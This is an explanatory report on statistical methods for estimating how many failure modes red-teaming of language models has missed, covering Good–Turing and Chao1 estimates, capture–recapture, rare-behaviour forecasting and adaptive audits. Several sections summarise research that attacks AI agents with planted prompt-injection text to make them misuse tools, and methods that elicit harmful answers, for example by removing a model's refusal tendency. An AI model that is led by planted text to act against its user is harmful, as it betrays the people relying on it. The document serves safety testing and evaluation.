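Suppose a tester runs a random sample of users' questions on the target model and collects 200 failures, which people confirm are real and sort into 30 modes. The tester wants to estimate both the probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode and the total number of modes. The probability can be low even when the model has hundreds of unfound modes, if hardly any user will ever encounter them.

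### Failure modes as species

An ecologist who catches 200 insects from 30 species may want to estimate how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to *fuzzing*, in which one program tests another by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is what it makes the tested program do, such as take a particular path through the code or trigger a particular bug. For a language model, each failure can correspond to an insect and its failure mode to the species.

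The estimates depend mainly on the rare modes. A mode with 40 failures gives little information about the modes still missing. But the tester nearly missed every mode with only one failure, and a sample with many such modes has probably missed others. The formulas therefore use *f*₁, the number of modes seen exactly once (singletons), and *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice, along with the number of failures *n* and the number of modes found *S*.

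Failure modes may remain unfound even after new ones become infrequent. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates this with a study by Efron and Thisted, who treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample and his words as species. New words appear quickly at first and then more slowly, but a slower rate doesn't mean that none remain.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose 12 of the tester's 30 modes occur once and six occur twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

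f₁/n = 12/200 = 6%.

To see why, we can compare each of the 200 failures with the other 199. The failure would have been new to a tester who had only those 199 if none of them shared its mode, which is true of 12 of the 200. The quantity being estimated is the total probability of all classes not yet seen, which statisticians call the *missing mass*.

The argument is exact for a sample of 199, so the estimate is slightly too high on average for a sample of 200. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, calculated this bias exactly and used a search algorithm to find better estimators. These had a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's, so it is hard to improve much on the simple formula.

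The right denominator depends on whether the estimate is for future failures or future questions. If the 200 failures came from 4,000 random questions, about 6% (12/200) of future failures will be of a new kind, but only 0.3% (12/4,000) of future questions will produce one.

Chance matters more than bias in a sample this small. The number of singletons could easily have been 8 or 16, giving 4% or 8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any set of classes, however common or rare each one is. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gap between f₁/n and the true missing mass is at most

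1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this worst-case error is 36 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 10,300 failures. The typical error is much smaller, but a tester who reports 6% should not imply that the true figure must be close to 6%.

### A lower bound on the number of modes

The usual estimate of the total number of modes is Chao1:

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 30 + 144/12 = 42.

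The formula is easiest to justify when all the rare modes are equally common. If each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the expected numbers of modes seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives λ²/λ² = 1, which is the term for unseen modes.

In the example, f₁ is twice f₂, so λ is 1. Each of the 12 unfound modes should appear about once in 200 failures, which gives it a probability of 0.5%. Together they have a probability of 6%, the same as the Good–Turing estimate.

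If some modes are rarer than others, the true number is higher. The same 6% could consist of 600 modes with a probability of 0.01% each, and a sample of 200 failures could hardly reveal the difference. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, though an estimated one that can itself come out too high by chance. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a corrected version,

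S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)),

which also works when f₂ is zero. Here it gives about 39 modes.

By these estimates, the tester has found at most about 71% of the modes (30 of 42), but those modes account for about 94% of failures. Either figure could be called "coverage", so the tester has to define the term in the report.

### How local search distorts the estimates

Now suppose the tester picks 10 of the 12 singletons and writes ten close variations of each. All 100 variations fail, each in the same mode as its seed.

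| | Random sample | After adding 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, *n* | 200 | 300 |
| Modes found, *S* | 30 | 30 |
| Modes seen once, *f*₁ | 12 | 2 |
| Modes seen twice, *f*₂ | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that the next failure is new | 6% | 0.7% |
| Estimated number of modes | 42 | 30.3 |

The tester has learned nothing about the missing modes, even though the list now looks almost complete. The next failure from a user is as likely as before to belong to an unlisted mode. In both formulas, repeated failures count as evidence that a mode is common, but these failures repeat only because the tester searched for them.

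The formulas assume independent draws from one distribution. Any search that uses earlier results to choose the next test, such as SEA or either of ProbeLLM's trees, breaks this assumption. A search for novelty can make the estimates too high. If an archive keeps one test per cell and the tester counts each cell as a mode, every mode appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is 100%.

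Fuzzing has the same problem. Many fuzzers are *greybox*, meaning they use feedback from the tested program to choose later inputs. Böhme tried the estimators on one of them, AFL, running it on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. He found that the bias was reasonably low and shrank as AFL generated more inputs.

Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) treated this *adaptive bias* as the main obstacle. As a greybox campaign continues, the chance that each new input reveals a particular error rises. Suppose that chance was one in a million during the first week and is now one in 10,000. A calculation that treats all the inputs alike gives too much weight to the unsuccessful first week, so an engineer who relies on it may stop too early. The paper introduced two new classes of estimators to deal with this bias.

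In 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still described adaptive bias as preventing accurate estimates of how much of a program's code a fuzzer can reach. They set out to test a proposal that the bias is smallest when f₁ equals f₂.

### A separate random sample

A simpler remedy, if the tester can draw from users' questions, is to search for failures with one set of tests and estimate what is missing with another. The tester first completes the list of failure modes by any method, then draws new questions at random. Suppose 1,000 new questions produce 50 failures, three of which belong to no mode on the list. The estimated chance that a failure belongs to an unlisted mode is 3/50, or 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%.

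This calculation doesn't require singletons, and the tester can compile the list in any way, as long as they finalize it before drawing the new questions. The disadvantage is that it requires many tests when failures are rare. If the target fails on only 1% of questions, finding 50 failures takes about 5,000 tests.

The tester should also choose the sample size in advance. Someone who recalculates after every batch and stops when the figure looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives a bound that allows for repeated checking.

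If a separate sample is impossible, the tester can at least check whether the estimator works. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing estimators on artificial programs where the right answer is known, and repeating the calculation with different sampling units. For a language model, the tester could treat each question as a unit, then each batch of questions. If the estimated number of failure modes changes a lot, the draws are probably not independent.

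### The share of users who meet an unseen defect

A developer releasing a program cares more about how many users will encounter the remaining bugs than about how many bugs remain. Ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply f₁/n to reports from a beta test. They treat each report as a random user's encounter with a bug and use f₁/n as an upper bound on the share of users who will encounter a bug that testing missed.

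The argument is based on a hypothetical endless supply of bugs so rare that none ever appears twice, and the formula attributes every singleton to this supply. But some singletons are ordinary bugs that happened to appear only once, so the formula overstates the missing share on average.

It doesn't overstate it in every sample. The authors simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs, where they knew the true missing share.

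| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true share | Samples where the estimate was at least the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 encounters, the supposed upper bound was too low in almost half of the samples. With 100 encounters, it held in 89% of samples, mostly because all 20 bugs had already appeared in about that many, so the true share was zero and no estimate could be too low. When one bug is missing, the true share is 5%, and the estimate reaches 5% only if five other bugs are singletons. The average sample had 0.63 singletons, so the bound failed in nearly every sample in which a bug was still missing. A developer who needs a limit that rarely fails has to add a margin for chance.

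The result also depends on whose encounters the tester counts. If beta testers are mostly programmers, the estimate applies to programmers. A bug tracker with one entry per bug can't supply the counts, because every bug would be a singleton and the estimate would be 100%. Every simulated encounter involved a bug, so a developer who wants the share of all users would also need to count users who met no bugs.

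Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound also covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, since nobody can reach a hidden bug without first getting past the one in front. This holds only for the version of the program that users tested. Suppose 10% of users crash at sign-in, and the developer fixes the crash before release. Those users now reach a payment page they had never seen, and f₁/n from the old reports gives no information about the bugs there. The same limit applies to a retrained language model, since retraining can create new failure modes as well as remove old ones.

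### How the grouping changes the answer

All these formulas assume that the tester can tell whether two failures belong to the same mode. If all 200 failures were grouped into one mode called "wrong answers", the estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode would be 0%. If each failure counted as its own mode, the estimate would be 100%, no matter how many failures the tester collected.

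Spangher and colleagues met the second problem in a study of prompts rather than failures. Their species were short pieces of text that improve a model's performance when added to a prompt, and they estimated how many they hadn't found. When they grouped the pieces very finely, nearly every piece was its own species, and the share of new species stayed near 1.

Smaller changes in grouping also affect the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used movement data from wearable sensors to estimate how much probability lay in states with few examples. Defining states by activity alone gave 14 states in one dataset. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share in poorly covered states rose as the definitions became finer, although the data hadn't changed.

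With automatic clustering, the estimated missing mass depends heavily on how the tester treats failures that fall outside every cluster. ProbeLLM's clustering algorithm left out about half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures. If a tester ignores these, the estimate is zero, because clusters must have a minimum size and so there are no singletons. Counting each one as its own mode raises the estimate to about 50%. Neither estimate would be valid here, because the failures came from a search, but a tester with a random sample would face the same choice.

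Estimates of the total number can be unstable even when the groups are clear. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked nine language models to name diseases, then used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many each would name if asked for 100 times as many additional answers. For one Mistral model, they estimated 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The first category is part of the second, so at least one estimate must be badly wrong.

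### Comparing two teams

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of modes from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. For failure modes, two teams test the same model separately and compare the modes they find.

Suppose team A finds 20 modes, team B finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Team A found ten of team B's 15 modes, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all modes, its 20 modes imply a total of 30. In general,

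estimated total = (modes found by A × modes found by B) / modes found by both.

The two teams found 25 different modes between them, so about five remain unfound. Unlike Good–Turing, this method doesn't require random draws from users' questions, so each team can search as it likes. But the searches must be independent, meaning that a mode on team A's list is no more or less likely than any other to be on team B's.

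| How the teams worked | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Different modes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| From the same list of known weaknesses | 20 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 21.4 |
| A mainly on medicine, B mainly on travel | 20 | 15 | 2 | 33 | 150 |

Teams that start from the same ideas find the same failure modes and conclude that almost none are left. Two automated auditors built on the same language model are likely to have this problem. Spangher and colleagues used more varied sources. They searched online, asked a language model for suggestions, and extracted text from prompts that another program had improved. They acknowledge that the suggestions were still not fully independent, because each source produced them in batches.

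Even teams that never communicate can underestimate the total, because some modes are easier to find than others. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of a model's 20 easy modes and a 10% chance of finding each of its 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 18 easy modes and four hard ones, and the two teams have 16.6 modes in common. The formula gives 22 × 22/16.6, or about 29 modes, when the true number is 60. The estimate mostly reflects the easy modes, nearly all of which the teams have already found.

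### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but a model that gives a billion answers a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily. Other methods can estimate the probability of a particular rare failure that a tester already has in mind, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical, but they don't estimate how many other failure modes remain unfound.

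A query that looks safe usually has a small chance of producing the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability* and forecasts how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set drawn from the same distribution.

The method turns each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

It fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to make the forecast. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000.

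| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Its chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

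The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The fitted line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can shift it a lot. The tests covered no more than 100,000 queries for each substance, and the forecasts depend on future users asking the same kinds of questions as those in the test.

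Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the target's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. With *k* samples, the estimate is

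(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls answer *x* harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose one particular harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 20% in the altered one. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 100 times. Each appearance gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.01%. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

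Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples on 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. However, they checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and excluded requests for which none of those samples was harmful, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the estimates.

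The wording of a request can matter more than these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of most requests, none of them intended to get past the target's safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A tester who measures the risk of one wording precisely may still know little about the risk when another user phrases the request differently.

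They also used their estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them, so versions of the same request were usually in both groups. This split tests whether the forecasts hold for new wordings, but not whether they hold for new kinds of request.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), report larger savings on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend its outputs with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. Among requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, the method identified those the model would accept at least once in 100,000 tries about as well as ordinary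 sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers. This saving applies to ranking requests by risk, and the test did not establish that the estimated rates are accurate. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that it may not be for other models or behaviours.

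## Coverage measured against a list, a grid or a statistical guarantee

Good–Turing estimates need random draws, which most searches don't make. Testers therefore often measure coverage against a reference set fixed in advance, such as a list of failure types, a grid of input features or a collection of known faults. This makes counting easy, but the result depends on what the set contains.

### Categories with at least one failure

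AI agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, and planted text can make an agent act against its user's wishes. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) searches for such failures and measures its coverage against a published three-level taxonomy. A category counts as covered once a test in it makes the agent fail. The table shows the results for an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

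| Level | Categories | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Techniques | 34 | 31 | 91% |
| Sub-techniques | 132 | 78 | 59% |

All three shares describe the same failures, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester states the level. The lowest share isn't necessarily the most accurate, because some sub-techniques may never work on this model, and then no search could reach 100%.

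A search that finds more failures can cover fewer categories. One version of the program worked through the whole taxonomy, making up to 529 attempts per scenario, and made the agent fail in 42.9% of the scenarios. Another version, with the same limit, kept reworking a single effective text. It made the agent fail in 67.0% of the scenarios but covered only 20 techniques.

Coverage also grows with the number of failures collected, so Damianakis and Psounis compared the searches again using 98 failures from each. Their search then covered 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival covered 20.4, a much smaller gap than in the original comparison, where the counts were 31 and 22.

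The coverage measurement is also circular, because the program wrote its tests from the same taxonomy used to measure its coverage. As a check, the researchers compared the embeddings of the successful texts, which requires no taxonomy. Over all scenarios, one rival's texts were as varied as theirs according to one embedding model and more varied according to another. Part of the program's lead therefore seems to come from the choice of taxonomy.

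Small counts can also produce large percentages. On the most resistant model, the paper reports that its method covered 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals, but the counts were five classes against four, two and one, with only four to six successful scenarios per search.

### How evenly the failures are spread

A category with one failure counts as much as a category with 100. To measure the balance between categories, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, another search for failures caused by planted text, use two formulas. If the list has *K* categories and pₖ is the share of failures in category *k*, then

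normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

Normalised entropy is 0 when all the failures are in one category and 1 when the failures are spread evenly across the categories. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two failures, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different categories. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of categories.

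Suppose three searches each run 100 tests and find 40 failures, so all have a yield of 40%. The list has four categories.

| Search | Failures in each category | Categories covered | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| C | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For search B, the large category contributes −0.925 ln 0.925, or 0.072, and each of the three small ones contributes −0.025 ln 0.025, or 0.092. The sum is 0.349, and dividing by ln 4 gives 0.25.

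A and B have the same yield and cover the same categories, so they differ only in the last two columns. But C beats B on both measures of balance even though it missed half the categories, so a tester also needs the number of covered categories. *K* has to include the empty categories too. If it counted only those with a failure, C would have a perfect entropy of 1.

Neither formula depends on the number of failures, so four failures, one per category, would get the same scores as search A. An even spread also may not be what the tester wants. If a model fails mostly in one category, evenly spread failures reflect the search method rather than the model's weaknesses.

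The result also depends on which list the tester uses. He et al. ran their search with four different language models writing the tests. Normalised entropy was between 0.77 and 0.79 for all four when measured over methods, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 when measured over types of resulting harm. The search with the lowest value was therefore balanced by method but concentrated on a few types of harm.

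### What a full grid leaves out

Another measure of coverage is the share of cells in an archive that contain a failing test. An archive is a table that keeps the best test for each combination of features. Suppose a tester sorts questions by ten subjects and four lengths and finds a failing question for each of the 40 cells, so coverage is 100%. All the questions are in English. If the tester adds language as a third feature, with five values, the archive has 200 cells and the same 40 questions fill 20% of them.

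A full grid shows only that the search covered the features the tester chose. It doesn't show that language was missing, and adding language doesn't show whether a fourth feature matters.

Empty cells are hard to interpret too. The model may handle those inputs correctly, the search may have been too weak, or no sensible input may fit the cell. In tests by He et al., an agent could be made to misuse 25 of 27 action tools, such as one for sending email, in one set of environments and 27 of 63 in another. They attribute the lower share to tasks in which several steps have to succeed before the agent can use a tool. The other 36 tools in the second set may therefore be safe, or just harder to reach.

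### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly any input runs nearly all of its code, and the network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training.

*DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test. The paper presented it as a much better measure of how thorough testing is than code coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

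The measure can be much easier to satisfy than these figures suggest. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports finding unusual behaviour even after coverage had reached 100%. This is possible because two inputs can activate the same neurons to different degrees. The network may get the first right and the second wrong, even though the second adds nothing to coverage.

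Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested the assumption that higher neuron coverage makes a better test set. They took existing algorithms that alter an input until the network makes a mistake, and added a reward for activating more varied neurons. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs, and produced a more uneven mix of predictions.

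Earlier methods that raised neuron coverage also searched for inputs that would fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that this search, rather than the higher coverage, probably explains the many failures they found. Researchers still disagree about newer versions of the measure, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a version that treats each layer of the network separately.

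The same mistake is possible with an archive. If a search fills more cells and finds more failures, the tester still has to run the same generator without the archive to check whether filling the cells helped.

### The share of known faults caught

A list of real faults avoids this problem, because testers want to catch every fault on it. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used programs submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest website that accepts a program only if it passes a hidden set of official tests. For each of 106 problems, five coding agents each wrote up to 50 test inputs, using only the problem statement and one correct solution.

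The list of known faults was 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. The agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of them, the official tests caught 93.6%, and the same number of random inputs caught about 83%. Although all of these programs had originally failed the official tests, those tests scored below 100% here, mostly because the researchers didn't count a program as caught if it only ran out of time.

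By this measure, the official tests do slightly better than any agent's tests. But Xie and colleagues also ran the agents' tests on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 of these as faulty, and the five agents' tests together exposed 906. If those 906 programs are used as the list of known faults, each agent's tests catch between 57% and 66% of them, and the official tests catch none. Neither list is neutral, because the official tests determined the first and the agents' tests determined the second.

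The researchers also had to keep invalid inputs from inflating the second list. They required several accepted solutions to agree on the right output and a separate program to confirm that each input obeyed the rules of the problem. This check removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on invalid inputs and left 906.

A large test set will usually catch more faults than a small one, so the study also uses a measure called cov@k, the expected share of faults caught by *k* inputs drawn at random from a test set. If *c* of a set's *n* inputs expose a particular fault, the chance that a draw of *k* includes at least one of them is

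1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With ten inputs, two of which expose the fault, a random five will catch it 78% of the time. Averaging this chance over all the faults gives cov@k.

On 41 recent problems from another contest site, one agent had a cov@50 of 95.2%, and the best of five other methods had 80.9%. The list held 63 faulty programs, each caught by at least one of the methods compared, so Xie and colleagues treat the figures as a ranking rather than as absolute rates. If another 100 faulty programs had escaped every method, counting them would have lowered the agent's share to about 37%.

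Lists of known faults are rare for language models, but researchers can create them by planting faults, as they did when testing Bloom on altered Claude models. A search that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones, which weren't designed to be recognisable.

### Fewer failures, but just as many kinds

Suppose a model has ten failure modes, each causing failures on 1% of inputs. A repair that makes every mode half as common cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%, but all ten modes remain. Removing five modes would give the same failure rate.

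He and colleagues measured both kinds of change when they tested three defences against planted text. They count each combination of harmful result, method and text location that succeeds at least once as a distinct vulnerability. The success rate is a yield, the share of tests that made the agent fail. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of simulated environments.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities | Methods that still worked |
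|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most in both sets, but MELON removed more distinct vulnerabilities, 18 against 12. That difference could be due to chance, because a second search might find a somewhat different set of vulnerabilities. None of the defences reduced the number of working methods, which Damianakis and Psounis use to argue for reporting coverage alongside success rates.

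The success rates also need careful interpretation, because the search adapts to each defence. In one group of office tasks, adding Spotlighting raised the success rate from 35.4% to 47.7%. The researchers suggest that clear refusals may have helped the search drop hopeless attempts early. If so, the higher success rate doesn't show that the defended agent was less safe.

The same study compared each half of its search alone with the two combined, which the ProbeLLM experiments did not do, although it used a different kind of target. Searching only for new kinds of failure found 81 distinct vulnerabilities with a success rate of 40.0%, only following up promising tests found 24 with a rate of 45.5%, and the combined search found 96 with a rate of 52.4%. This is evidence for dividing the budget, but if each half kept its limit of eight tests per round, the combined search ran twice as many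 tests as either half alone.

### When two success rates are comparable

The *AUTOPI* and *ASPIRE* papers both report an "attack success rate" on AgentDojo but define it differently. He et al. divide successful tests by all tests. Damianakis and Psounis count a scenario as a success if any of several hundred attempts works. A method that works once in 1,000 independent attempts has a success rate of 0.1% by the first definition and, with 529 attempts per scenario, 41% by the second.

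In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such mismatches are common. They compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two numbers don't estimate the same quantity.

They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing, which depends on the requests tested, the number of attempts and the definition of success. *Measurement validity* requires that each figure measures its quantity accurately. A comparison fails this second condition if the judge wrongly reports more successes on one model than on another, even if both models face the same tests.

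A success rate can still be useful to the team that measured it. A developer who tests two versions of a model with the same requests, budget and judge has met many of the requirements for comparing them. Coverage figures need the same care, since a result of 31 out of 34 techniques and a result of 96 distinct vulnerabilities have no common unit.

### Audits that can stop at any time

A tester breaks the assumptions of ordinary significance tests by using earlier results to choose the next test and stopping once the evidence looks convincing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows both.

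They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction ε of all inputs and has an average score below a threshold *q*. With ε = 5% and *q* = 0.85, for example, a model has a failure mode if it gets less than 85% right on some group containing at least 5% of users' questions.

This definition covers more than patterns with a common cause. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of questions, scattered without any pattern. Those questions and another 4% that it answers correctly form a group with a prevalence of 5% and an average score of 0.8. The group counts as a failure mode, although nobody could describe it or find it without testing most of the questions.

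The method tests two hypotheses at once:

- The *model's null* is that every group with a prevalence of at least ε has an average score of at least *q*. Rejecting it means that the audit has found evidence of a failure mode.
- The *auditor's null* is that, within a budget of *m* tests, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups with average scores below *q*. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this audit.

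To test the model's null, the auditor makes imaginary bets, starting with a stake of 1. Before each test, they pick a group they suspect and draw an input from it at random. After the test, the simplest version multiplies the stake by the result's probability if the group's average score were some lower value, divided by its probability if the average were *q*. With *q* = 0.85 and a lower value of 0.5, a failure multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.15, or 3.33, and a pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59.

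| Test | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | 3.33 |
| 2 | passes | 1.96 |
| 3 | passes | 1.15 |
| 4 | fails | 3.84 |
| 5 | fails | 12.8 |
| 6 | passes | 7.54 |
| 7 | fails | 25.1 |

If the group's true average is exactly 0.85, the expected multiplier is 0.15 × 3.33 + 0.85 × 0.59, or 1, so the bet is fair. If the average is higher, the auditor loses on average. So when no failure mode exists, earlier results can't help the auditor choose a winning group, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the audit continues. The auditor can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and report a failure mode at the 5% significance level. In the table, this happens at the seventh test.

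The auditor can choose any group that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs, but not a particular input within it. If they pick a question they already know will fail, they are making a bet they can't lose, and the guarantee no longer holds. The same applies if they choose a smaller group of close variations on a known failure. If a generator produces the tests, the result applies to the inputs it tends to produce, which may differ from those of real users.

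An auditor may also need many tests to find a bad group, and the early bets would then use up most of the stake. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times. They also estimate the lower value from earlier results instead of fixing it in advance.

### What a pass certifies

The method tests the auditor's null with a second stake that grows when the model passes. It can start using this stake only at test *m*, because before then an auditor who has found nothing might still find a failure mode within the budget. The researchers prove that no valid test could do better than chance before that point. If each pass multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.85, the stake needs 27 passes in a row to reach 20, so with *m* = 40 the earliest possible verdict comes at test 66.

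A pass applies only to the audit strategy used, so a weak auditor who keeps choosing easy questions will pass a bad model. In the version the method actually tests, a pass means that at least one group chosen from test *m* onwards had an average score of *q* or higher.

A tester can conclude that the model has no failure mode only if the search strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the strategy selects eventually have average scores below *q*. For such strategies, the researchers prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit. A pass after 66 tests doesn't rule out failure modes or show how many remain.

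Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In some runs the simulated model was weak in chemistry, with an accuracy of 25% to 40% in the worst case. The adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict which questions would fail. It detected the weakness more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, which often passed a model with a failure mode. An auditor given the location of the weakness needed only about 15 to 25 answers. When the model had no weakness, all the methods passed it at high rates.

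The researchers also audited a real system that extracts information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 28 kinds of information in 81 notes and agreed with the system 88% of the time overall, but only 58% for the worst kind. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the kinds with low agreement. The version with divided stakes and estimated values detected the problem most often.

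The paper reports reliable conclusions from as few as 20 observations. With the budget of 40 used in the main experiments, an audit that ended after 20 could report only a failure mode, not a pass. The weak groups were also large: chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and 11 of the 28 kinds of clinical information fell below the threshold. A group near the 5% minimum would be harder to find, and an auditor might need many more tests before the bets began to win.
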